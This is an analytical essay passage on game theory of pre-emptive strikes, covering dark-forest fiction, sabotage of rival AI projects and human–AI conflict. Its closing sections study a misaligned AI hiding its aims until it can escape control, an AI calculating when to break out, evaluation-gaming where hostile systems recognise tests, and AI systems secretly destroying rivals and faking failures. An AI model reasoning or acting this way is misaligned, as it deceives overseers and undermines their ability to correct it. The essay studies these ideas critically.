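Let *w* be the probability that any unseen player acts. Striking is better even in the worst case as long as the gain when nobody else acts, (1 − *w*)*m*, is at least as large as the possible loss when somebody does, *wa*(*n* − 1). That gives Dam's threshold:

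*w* ≤ *m*/(*m* + *a*(*n* − 1))

In the example, the threshold is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9) = 0.445. Striking is V's better choice whenever V believes the chance that unseen players will act is at most 44.5%. Dam's thresholds for longer periods are lower, unless unseen players never help V.

| Later steps | Threshold if unseen players may help V | Threshold if they never help V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
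| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The sharp fall to 0.039 comes from the possibility of an extremely good protector. V has a 10% chance of dying in each step even if nobody attacks, so over 200 later steps a strike gains it only about 7.3 steps. A protector that made V nearly immortal could gain it up to 179 steps. The right-hand column is better suited to readers who think such protectors are absurd, and there the length of the period hardly matters.

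The threshold also depends on how far away an unseen player might be. Over six later steps, it is 0.398 if such a player might be close enough to respond in the first step, but 0.768 if none could respond before the fifth. Dam's V can't rely on the higher figure because it can never be certain that it has detected everyone nearby.

When the probability that an unseen player acts is above the threshold, some belief about unseen players would favor another course, but striking can still be the better choice. Suppose V is certain that an unseen enemy will attack in the first later step whatever V does, with a 50% chance of success. The probability is then 100%, yet V still expects 2.26 steps from striking and 1.90 from doing nothing.

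The threshold also applies to peaceful advice. When help is possible, the threshold is below one half for every course, unless V knows that the alternatives would destroy V. Dam writes that his results "recommend no course." They show that facts about one dangerous neighbor cannot justify a strike without some belief about everyone else. The example is a hard test of this because it assumes certainty that the neighbor will attack, which strengthens the case for striking and which Liu's hunters never have.

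### How a strike can turn an attacker away

Striking could also make an attacker safer from someone it has never seen, even someone it cannot threaten. Dam's example has two unseen enemies, a weak one (A) and a strong one (B). B can attack only once and wants to destroy as much as it can. B knows where V is, but A does not.

If V does nothing, B attacks it, because B can expect to destroy 0.891 units by attacking V and 0.847 by attacking somebody else. If V strikes U, the strike reveals V to A, which attacks V before B acts. A succeeds only about a tenth of the time, but that chance lowers what B can expect to destroy by attacking V to 0.803 units, so B attacks somebody else. Over seven steps, V survives for an average of 4.87 if it strikes U and 1.97 if it does nothing, even though U was never going to attack it.

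The effect occurs only if B's other target is worth between 0.803 and 0.891 and A's attack lands before B's, so it is a poor basis for planning. Dam uses the case as a counterexample to Korhonen and Yu's assumption that a visible strike must make unseen enemies more dangerous.

Three-way duels, which game theorists call truels, are similarly hard to predict. According to *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, the weakest player is the most likely to survive in many versions, especially when players may decline to shoot. This seems to favor staying out of sight while the strong fight each other. But the paper also constructs an equilibrium in which the strongest player is the most likely to survive, for a game in which the two stronger players act before the weakest.

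### When many hunters see the same target

A newly discovered planet might survive because each hunter leaves the attack to another. Navarro and Pereau examine this possibility in what they call the world-killer game. Each hunter gains *v* if somebody destroys the planet, and a hunter that attacks loses *c*, which is less than *v*. This is a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone wants the job done but would rather someone else did it.

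Suppose all hunters launch with the same probability. A hunter that launches gets *v* − *c* for certain, and one that waits gets *v* unless nobody else launches. In equilibrium these must be equal, so the chance that nobody else launches is *c*/*v*. If launching costs a tenth of what the planet's destruction is worth, the results are:

| Hunters | Chance that a given hunter launches | Chance that at least one launches |
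|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 23% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 90% |

As the number of hunters grows, each becomes much less likely to fire, but the planet's chance of being hit never falls below 1 − *c*/*v*, or 90%. A larger group is also more likely to include a fanatic who ignores the risk. If 0.5% of hunters are fanatics, a group of a thousand has a 99.3% chance of including at least one.

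The attack in this game is anonymous, so *c* does not include punishment. If witnesses could identify the attacker, they would also face a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a witness loses 60% as much by punishing an aggressor as it gains from the aggressor's removal. In a large crowd, the chance that somebody punishes the aggressor is still about 40%, well above the 17.5% that made waiting safer in the two-player example. So free-riding weakens punishment but does not make it negligible, and the hunters' behavior depends largely on whether anyone can tell who attacked.

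Konrad (2024), in *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes*, considers several targets that can neutralize raiders before they attack. The targets act independently, and the order in which they decide affects the number of raids. In a simple version, two raiders face a rich target and a poor one. Each target can neutralize one raider, and a lone raider always chooses the rich target.

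If the poor target decides first, it removes one raider to save itself. The rich target then has to remove the other, and there are no raids. If the rich target decides first, removing one raider does not help it, because the other would still raid it and the poor target would have no reason to act. So the rich target does nothing, the poor target removes one raider, and the other raids the rich target. Konrad finds that there are fewest raids when the least attractive targets act first.

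With three raiders and two targets, neither target can save itself by removing one raider, so neither tries. Dam quotes Konrad's general result that targets neutralize no raiders when the raiders outnumber them. Here, more raiders increase the danger but make a pre-emptive strike less useful.

### Victims attacked one at a time

A witness may also stay out because it thinks the attack does not concern it. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models an attacker facing two potential victims, the first known to be more tempting. Fighting alone is worse for a victim than surrendering, but fighting together is better. If the second victim knew it was next, it would join the first, and the first would resist. But it sees only the attack on its neighbor and cannot tell whether it is next. In 1938 Hitler presented his claim to the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part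 of Czechoslovakia, as a limited grievance, which delayed a common response to the larger threat.

In one example, joining the fight leaves the second victim with a 20% chance of being conquered, and the fighting does it 40% as much harm as conquest would. It therefore joins only if it thinks it has more than a 60% chance of being next. Let *c* be an attacker's loss from attacking, on a scale where the most valuable possible target is worth 1. Under the example's assumptions, an attacker willing to attack the first victim is also willing to attack the second with probability (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*). At *c* = 0.1 this probability is 82%, so the second victim joins. At *c* = 0.3 it is 54%, so the second victim can reasonably stay out.

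Raising *c*, so that the attacker loses more by attacking, can therefore make the victims less safe. When *c* is between 0.2 and 0.25, the victims would resist together, so the attacker never attacks. Just above 0.25, the chance of an attack jumps from zero to about 94%, and the second victim's chance of being attacked jumps to 56%. An attacker that accepts a large loss to attack one target seems to have a special reason for wanting it, which reassures everyone else. Resisting together is still an equilibrium above 0.25, so the jump happens only if the victims fail to settle on it.

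Che and colleagues also find that the bystander becomes more alarmed as the attacker's interest in the two victims becomes more closely linked. That makes Liu's hunters unusually easy to recognize as a general threat. They destroy whoever they find, so every witness has good reason to think it is next, which it wouldn't have if the hunter had a plausible private grudge against its victim. Another reason the model fits a galaxy badly is that its bystander can join the first victim's defense, while a witness light-years away can only respond after the victim is dead.

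### Attacks that nobody can trace

A witness must also know whom to punish. If witnesses can trace only half of all strikes, the chance that one of them would destroy an attacker it identified has to be above 35% for the overall chance of punishment to exceed the 17.5% in the two-player example. If they can trace only one strike in ten, the overall chance is at most 10%, which is too low even if witnesses are certain to respond.

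An attack might be hard to trace. Korhonen estimates that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble could detect the heat of a probe approaching at 12% of the speed of light only 12 to 24 hours before impact, so a distant witness might learn that a planet had died without ever seeing the weapon. *Colder Wars*, an essay that starts from the pre-emptive invasion in the novel *Ender's Game*, disagrees with Korhonen and argues that mutual assured destruction will not work in outer space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. Those claims would be much more likely to hold if weapons could not be traced.

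Deterrence can weaken further when an attack could have come from any of several parties. Dam's survey includes a 2020 model by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in which a defender cannot be sure which of several possible attackers struck. More aggression by one attacker encourages the others, because it draws suspicion away from them. If three suspects seem equally likely to attack, the defender gives each a one-in-three chance of being responsible. If one becomes eight times as likely to attack as either of the others, the chance for each of those two falls to 10%, and either can attack with much less fear of retaliation. The defender may also retaliate against the wrong party. Dam notes that a hostile outsider could trick two civilizations into fighting each other.

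### Threatening to expose both sides

Luo Ji uses unseen attackers as a deterrent by threatening to reveal the positions of both Trisolaris and Earth. Navarro and Pereau model this threat as a deterrence game in which revealing the positions leads to the annihilation of both planets.

Suppose conquering Earth would gain the Trisolarans a quarter as much as they would lose by dying out. They should hold back if an invasion has more than a 20% chance of destroying them. That chance is the probability that Luo Ji carries out his threat multiplied by the probability that a hunter acts on the broadcast. He therefore needs to seem more than 20% likely to carry out the threat if hunters always act, or more than 40% likely if they act half the time.

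The threat to broadcast is hard to believe because carrying it out saves nobody. Once the invasion has begun, broadcasting would bring revenge but also destroy any chance humanity had of surviving under Trisolaran rule. In *Death's End*, the third novel, the Trisolarans attack as soon as a gentler successor takes over the switch, correctly expecting that she won't use it.

Luo Ji's deterrent works only if unseen hunters destroy worlds that have done nothing to them, while Korhonen's unseen witnesses need to punish only aggressors. In a galaxy with witnesses but no hunters, revealing the two positions would be an empty threat, and Luo Ji would do better to broadcast news of the invasion.

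## States that might attack rival AI projects

Governments competing to build advanced AI also have reason to fear a possible technological explosion. A government that expects a rival's project to succeed might attack it while the rival is still too weak to dominate anyone. The political scientist Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), considers preventive attack the most relevant route from the AI race to war.

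### The belief in a decisive lead

The fear is mostly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole access to it could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even escape the threat of nuclear retaliation. The paper also argues that Russia would not be reassured if America said its superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. This is the commitment problem again, since today's government cannot bind a much stronger later one.

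The analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that anyone would get such a lead, because American and Chinese AI seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that months could be enough after an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the prospect of doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. At those speeds, a three-month lead would equal two and a half to thirty years of ordinary progress.

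In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would let a state disarm a nuclear rival. The attacker would have to disable nearly all of the rival's weapons in an operation that nobody can rehearse. The defender could add decoys, cut its weapons off from computer networks, or hide bombs near the attacker's ports. Missile defenses would face similar problems. Fearon still worries that small improvements in first-strike weapons could make a crisis more dangerous, and that some of the countermeasures would themselves be risky.

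If Mueller is right, a state could start a war to prevent a kind of dominance that was never possible. He points out that the decision to attack depends on what leaders believe AI will do, so he advises whoever is ahead not to exaggerate AI's military potential. He admits that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper proposes managing the danger through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if any state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The main states involved would be the United States and China.

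The sabotage would escalate in steps. A worried state would start by spying on the project and stating its objections, then covertly interfere with the training of new models. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on data centers, and finally destroy them with missiles or other weapons. Each step would show how alarmed the state was and give the rival a chance to stop. Hendrycks and his coauthors think states that expect this response will not attempt to win outright and will be pushed toward agreements they can verify.

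The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a project before anyone can use its results, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption. In the terms used here it is mostly preventive, because the target may be months or years away from being able to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would be tempted to sabotage each other's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM, so the useful part of the proposal is its rules, which might keep sabotage limited. Governments would publish their escalation ladders, discuss which activities they consider intolerable, build data centers away from cities, and let others verify what the computers are doing. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals lost hope of stopping them. Hendrycks and Khoja hope these arrangements will hold for some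 years, until states can replace them with something more stable.

The scheme works only if states can see each other's projects, recognize a dangerous one in time, disable it, and keep the resulting conflict limited. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the scheme needs changes to meet the usual conditions for deterrence. Wildeford is more dismissive in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

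### What rivals can see

Large data centers are hard to hide but may be a poor guide to progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had used considerably less money and hardware than American developers, partly because of better algorithms. A government that watched only chips and buildings could miss a similar advance. It could also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

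Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has secretly begun a bid for dominance. The table uses invented error rates to show how much these mistakes matter at three levels of visibility.

| Visibility | Real bids that raise an alarm | Innocent projects that raise an alarm | Chance of a bid after an alarm | Chance of a bid without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable inspections | 95% | 1% | 83% | 0.3% |
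| Ordinary spying | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Heavy concealment | 50% | 20% | 12% | 3.2% |

With ordinary spying, seven out of ten alarms are false. A state that attacks only when it thinks a bid is at least 20% likely would still attack after an alarm, because three in ten are real. Under heavy concealment it would never attack, because no alarm would raise its estimate to 20%. But a state so afraid of being dominated that it attacks when it thinks a bid is only 3% likely would attack under heavy concealment even without an alarm. Secrecy therefore protects a project from a cautious rival but puts it in more danger from a desperate one, and believing that superintelligence is decisive makes a rival more desperate.

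A false alarm also becomes more likely over time. If an innocent project has a 10% chance of raising one each year, the chance of at least one is 27% over three years and 65% over ten. This is one way to understand Sarah Kreps's argument, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in his chapter that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety and security. A faster race would also give a government less time to check each alarm.

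Better spying has its own dangers. An agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the research too, and the victim may not be able to tell whether the agent came to measure or to steal. States might also spread false information to make their projects look less advanced. This would be a sensible precaution against sabotage, but it would also make honest reassurances less believable.

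### When a project crosses the line

The clearest threshold in *Superintelligence Strategy* is the intelligence recursion. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years under most projections, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds if it turned out to be faster. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so both estimates are conjecture.

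Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs exact thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is limited because everyone notices when a power grid fails, while a data center where AI systems design their successors may look from outside much like one where they help human researchers. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, in which AI systems design their successors, so a state could also cross the line through a company's ordinary business plans, without any political decision to seek dominance.

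### Sabotage that stops a project without deterring it

Frontier AI projects currently look vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja note that their data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. But the ability to destroy a project does not necessarily deter anyone from starting it.

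Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a state loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or a rival destroys it. If a project costs 5% of what success would be worth, and sabotage merely ends the project, then starting one is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 5% chance of escaping sabotage. Sabotage that works 90% of the time would therefore fail to deter the state. If the state tries once a year for ten years, there is a 65% chance that at least one attempt escapes.

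Sabotage would deter the attempt only if the state stood to lose more than the project itself, but adding a punishment would raise the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to continue. Threats aimed specifically at the recursion might steer the state toward less risky methods, and protecting the project would use up money it could have spent on research. If the state ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know how determined it was. These benefits are real, but they mostly delay the project.

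### Keeping a limited attack limited

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, the ability to identify who carried out an attack. The risk of losing a project can discourage a state even if it will never know who is responsible. However, they also want states to use early sabotage to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival will miss that message if it blames a software fault or the wrong country, and the first and safest steps of the ladder are the easiest to misread.

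Hendrycks and his coauthors want data centers far from cities, so that an attack kills few people and is less likely to cause a wider war. Mueller's chapter, however, notes that putting likely targets near civilians can make a threat of retaliation more believable, because the victim would find it harder to let the attack pass. Remote data centers make sabotage safer for everyone, including the attacker, so they also make it more tempting.

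Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's work. They see this as a danger of the race and a reason to keep projects open to smaller interventions. That defense is fair, but publishing a ladder of sabotage may make the lower steps more acceptable to governments that read about it.

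### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind the race to superintelligence but argue that they are reasons not to race. A state has reason to race only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and other states know this. But states that know this also have reason to attack the leader.

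The leader would avoid this danger in any of three cases. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the leader would not need to beat them. The leader might keep its progress secret, but this is unlikely because the project would need huge data centers, large amounts of power and many researchers. Or its rivals might expect to win, but this requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

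The leader in an AI race gains little if spies can copy its research. Security good enough to stop them gives a rival that falls behind more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict, though players in a game do not face the consequences of a real war.

A state that builds superintelligence first still has to control it. A decisive advantage would probably require a rapid jump in capabilities, since rivals would catch up with or interrupt a slow rise. But a rapid jump leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. Even a controllable superintelligence would give a few people overwhelming power over their own country, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States.

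Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches these payoffs only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) If *x* is the chance that the other state holds back, a state's expected payoff is 10*x* from holding back and 2*x* + (1 − *x*) from racing, so holding back is better whenever *x* is above one ninth. With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it thinks the other is 85% likely to race.

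That result depends on valuing winning at 2. Somebody who thought superintelligence easy to control might value it at 9, and restraint would then be better only if *x* were above one half. If winning is worth more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side always does better by racing although both would prefer mutual restraint. Racers and their critics therefore disagree mostly about how bad winning would be.

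In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. To change this decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%, which it could do even if verification were far from perfect.

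### Hiding and dispersing the computers

A state that fears sabotage may want to move its computers underground or spread them over many sites. This makes an attack less likely to work, but it takes time, and a rival may attack before the move is complete.

Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival achieved dominance and 15 if it attacked the rival's project. There is a 20% chance that the rival will eventually bid for dominance, and an attack today would prevent the bid 90% of the time. If the state attacks now, its expected loss is 15 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 17. If it waits and attacks only when it sees a bid, and the attack still works 90% of the time, its expected loss falls to 0.2 × (15 + 0.1 × 100) = 5.

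Now suppose the rival has begun to spread its project over 20 sites, and the attacker would have to hit every one. With a 90% chance of success at each site, the chance of hitting all 20 is about 12%. Once the project is dispersed, attacking would no longer be worthwhile even against an obvious bid, so a state that waits has to accept the 20% risk and an expected loss of 20. Attacking today is now the better choice, because its expected loss is 17. Starting to disperse a project can therefore provoke the attack that dispersal was meant to prevent, even though the project would be protected once dispersal was finished.

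Poor visibility also favors striking early, but less strongly. If sabotage still works 90% of the time, striking early makes sense in this example only if the state expects to fail to detect more than four out of five bids. Moderately good intelligence is enough to make waiting worthwhile, as long as the project remains vulnerable.

Secrecy and dispersal can also conflict. Katzke and Futerman note that strict security tends to concentrate a project in a few guarded places, where a single attack could destroy it. Spreading the project out gives spies more places to enter. For now, the largest training runs need the largest data centers, but Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms or methods for training one model across many sites could change this.

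### Whether inspectors reduce fear or choose targets

A rival can learn from inspections what a project is doing, but it may also learn where to attack. This added risk is fairly small for large data centers, because satellites can already find them. In the example above, having a target list even encourages a state to wait, because it is confident that it can strike later.

This reverses the Cold War case for protecting missiles, which was that a country might fire unprotected missiles for fear of losing them. A data center that is still training a model cannot fire at anyone. The advantage disappears once the data center runs systems that a military depends on. A target list also always helps an aggressor that wanted to attack anyway. Mueller mentions one such aggressor, a state that already has AGI and attacks others to keep its lead.

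Inspectors may learn too much in other ways. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look nearly the same, so an inspector would need access to code, training data and plans. AI is also used throughout the economy and military, so that access would expose many other secrets. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces.

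Katzke and Futerman reach a more hopeful conclusion using an earlier version of the same theory. They agree that nobody can control AI in general, but they think a project to build superintelligence would stand out because of its size, and that states could keep its computers separate from military ones. Their argument depends on how different such a project looks from the largest commercial ones. If companies reach superintelligence by training each product a little larger than the last, there may be no separate project to inspect.

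Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form "AI cartels" that agree to make military AI recognizable, for example by giving it distinct hardware. This could reduce suspicion about drones and other weapons, but it would do much less to reduce suspicion about recursive self-improvement inside a civilian laboratory.

### Making a lost race survivable

MAIM is meant to keep peace by leaving AI projects vulnerable, whereas some researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, want to make countries harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defenses against whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival develops, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*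 similarly proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

Protecting data centers may provoke a rival to attack before the work is finished, while preparing to survive a rival's success reduces what a state stands to lose by waiting. In the earlier example, if being overtaken would cost the state 60 instead of 100, its expected loss would be 16.2 if it attacked during the rival's dispersal and 12 if it did nothing, so it would no longer have a reason to strike.

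A state that is overtaken may also be able to recover. A RAND report argues that in plausible intermediate scenarios, countries that lose the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later by coping better with the disruption AI causes. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States develop the technology first, then copy it and put it to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy what China hoped to copy. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones to what a monopoly on superintelligence would mean. Neither view rests on direct evidence of what Chinese leaders would do.

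Mueller recommends talks between the two countries about shared risks, which might make the existing situation at least a little more acceptable to both. Talks could also let a government ask about an alarming sign before acting on it. The government would learn little from a reassuring answer, since a state secretly racing for superintelligence would give the same one. Talks would be more useful if they led to inspections, or if a government used them to offer evidence that a rival could check for itself.

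## AI systems against people and against each other

States that race for superintelligence usually assume the winner will control what it builds. If the winner can't, the AI system itself becomes a rival. AI researchers call a system *misaligned* when its goals differ from the ones its makers wanted, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Misaligned systems could come into conflict with people and with each other.

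### Why people and AI systems might fail to make a deal

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's bargaining model of war to people and AI systems of roughly equal power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have almost no reason to bargain with us.

Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything the two sides are fighting over. People think they have a 90% chance of winning, while the AI systems put people's chance at 60%. People will demand at least 72% of the total (0.9 × 0.8) and the AI systems at least 32% (0.4 × 0.8). That adds up to 104%, so no split satisfies both. At this level of destruction, a deal becomes impossible once people's estimate of their own chance exceeds the AI systems' estimate of it by more than 25 percentage points.

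Goldstein expects large disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Nobody can calculate a system's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. Nobody has fought AI systems before, and some weapons, such as biological ones, would not hurt a computer. The fighting might also be over information and computer networks, where past wars are a poor guide. Engineers understand little of how a trained system reaches its decisions, and such systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations.

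Goldstein notes that a war may be equally hard for both sides to predict, in which case the difficulty would not make them disagree about who would win. But he thinks they may interpret evidence differently, and each has a reason to bluff. Many people may assume that AI can never be more than an obedient tool. Anyone who believes this will put people's chance of winning at 100% and see nothing to bargain about.

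Even if people and AI systems agreed about their present strength, they could still have reason to fight, because AI systems might soon become much stronger. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect this growth: developers keep adding data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may improve themselves. People would then have a preventive motive to attack before the systems became stronger, and a system that expected such an attack would have a pre-emptive motive to attack first.

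Some of the deals people would most want also shift power. A system that accepts an off-switch lets people defeat it whenever they like, while people who let a system improve itself may be unable to stop it later. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, but people could permit it in small steps. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, a single step would have to change the chance of winning by about 25 percentage points to make war unavoidable between patient rivals. A long series of small steps could still cause the same problem more slowly. An off-switch is harder to introduce in steps because it either works or it doesn't.

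If a war started, it might be hard to limit. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the fighting and 0.1 if both wage total war. A side that wages total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to be restrained too. To predict this, human armies often use what Schelling called focal points, which are conspicuous limits such as a coastline or a ban on gas. These work best when they restrain both sides, but AI systems may have no civilians or cities to protect, and their data centers may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating equivalents, such as an AI territory in Antarctica or a published list that matches each human city with a group of computers.

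### Hiding until it is strong enough

An AI system may be able to hide its aims or abilities from the people who built it, though it cannot easily hide its existence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls one possible result a *treacherous turn*, in which the system behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise change it or switch it off, and turns against them once they can no longer stop it. Almost any goal gives the system a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off, so it need not hate anyone or value survival for its own sake.

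Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of escaping human control if it tries today and a 60% chance if it tries in two years. Waiting is better if the system has more than a one-in-six chance of avoiding discovery and replacement until then. But developers replace their systems often, and the successor may have different goals. If the system had a 90% chance of being discovered or replaced within two years, waiting would give it only a 6% chance of escaping, so it would do better to try now.

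Good behavior by an AI system is weak evidence of good aims, much like a message of peace from a rival civilization. Suppose 10% of systems conceal hostile aims, and each of these reveals them in 1% of tests. After a system passes 100 tests, the chance that it is hostile is still about 4%. If hostile systems can recognize every test, the chance stays at 10%. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, mention an experiment in which a deliberately misaligned model reasoned that it should hide its goal until it had passed every evaluation.

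People do have some advantages in studying an AI system that Liu's hunters lack in studying a planet. People can run the same system thousands of times, put it in made-up situations, and record its internal calculations while it responds.

### Whether legal rights would change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein want to give a misaligned system a better option than hiding or fighting. The law now treats AI systems as property. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts would help the company if the system resisted. Threatening to punish the system would not deter it, because it already expects the worst. The company benefits from the replacement, but the system's resistance could harm anyone.

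They represent this situation as follows, with people's payoff first.

| | AI systems hold | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People hold** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **People attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does. Salib and Goldstein concede that a stag hunt or some other game might fit better, but they chose the hardest case.

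A right not to be deleted might not be enough. In one version of their model, people get 3,500 by exploiting AI systems, while the systems get 1,500 by obeying and would get 1,000 by rebelling. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, this arrangement fails because people can't give the systems the 1,000 that makes obeying worthwhile and still keep the 3,000 they would get by leaving the systems alone. The systems would also doubt that people would keep respecting a right that only makes people worse off.

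Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the basic private rights to make contracts, own property, and sue over harm, which corporations already have. No court could enforce a contract not to wipe out the other side, since the court might not survive the breach. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack. The two sides can also keep trading after that.

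This makes peace possible, but war is still possible too. If the other side attacks, attacking in return still gives 1,000 and trading gives nothing, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. When all future trade is worth 5,001, a side should trade only if it thinks the other has less than about a 0.1% chance of attacking. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83%.

Salib and Goldstein also leave out impatience, and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. That is true only for very patient traders. If each deal counts 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, which is less than 5,000. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the discount must be below 0.06% per deal. That is about 20% a year for traders who make one deal a day, but only about 0.7% a year for those who make one a month. A risk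 that trade will break down has the same effect as impatience.

An AI system could also trade until it was rich enough to attack safely. Salib and Goldstein answer that it would usually gain more by continuing to trade, and that owning property gives it something the law can take away. Their answer holds only while people have something to offer that AI systems want.

Salib and Goldstein argue that people might still have work to sell to AI systems, even if the systems become better at every task. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that time is worth $500, so she pays an accountant $300. A system short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for more valuable work. But if it is short of energy, people use up what it needs most. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive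 to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Their proposal is therefore most useful while AI systems still depend on people, and it may fail after that, when people most need protection.

### A silent war between AI systems

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer A. Nobody applies the dark forest argument to AI systems that threaten each other. A. Nobody argues that an advanced system would conceal itself, map a rival's processors and backups, and destroy the rival in a single strike lasting seconds. It would use hacked robots, drones or manipulated people to destroy any offline copies, and make the loss look like an ordinary technical failure. It would eventually turn on people too, because they could build another rival.

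The presence of one hunter among many AI systems doesn't mean the others must strike first. A writer using the name A. Nobody argues that it does, and that war among AI systems is therefore nearly certain even if 99% of them would rather cooperate. But in Ou's model, if a rival has a 1% chance of being hostile and peaceful systems don't attack, striking is safer only if strikes succeed more than 99% of the time. If each of 100 other systems has that 1% chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one is a hunter, but destroying a peaceful system leaves the hunter in place and may show it where the attacker is.

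The argument therefore depends on nearly perfect strikes, which are hard to combine with nearly perfect concealment. To destroy every backup, an attacker has to know where they all are, and finding out usually means breaking into the rival's computers, which the rival may notice. Suppose the rival has ten backups, confirming the location of each carries a 5% risk of discovery, and a guess is right 80% of the time. An attacker that confirms all ten locations has a 60% chance of staying unnoticed (0.95¹⁰). Guessing all ten has an 11% chance of being right (0.8¹⁰), and no mixture of the two methods gives the attacker more than a 60% chance of locating every backup unnoticed.

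Nobody expects the attacker to wait until it is certain. Waiting gives the rival time to make more copies or attack first, and a weaker system might launch a crude early attack just to disrupt a stronger one's preparations. Destroying offline backups by force would be hard to miss, even if nobody could tell who did it.

A. Nobody suggests watching for advanced AI projects that fail permanently for no apparent reason, but also expects the winner to disguise such failures and falsify research data. A lack of suspicious failures would therefore not count against the theory, which makes it very hard to test.

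### Several systems that keep each other in check

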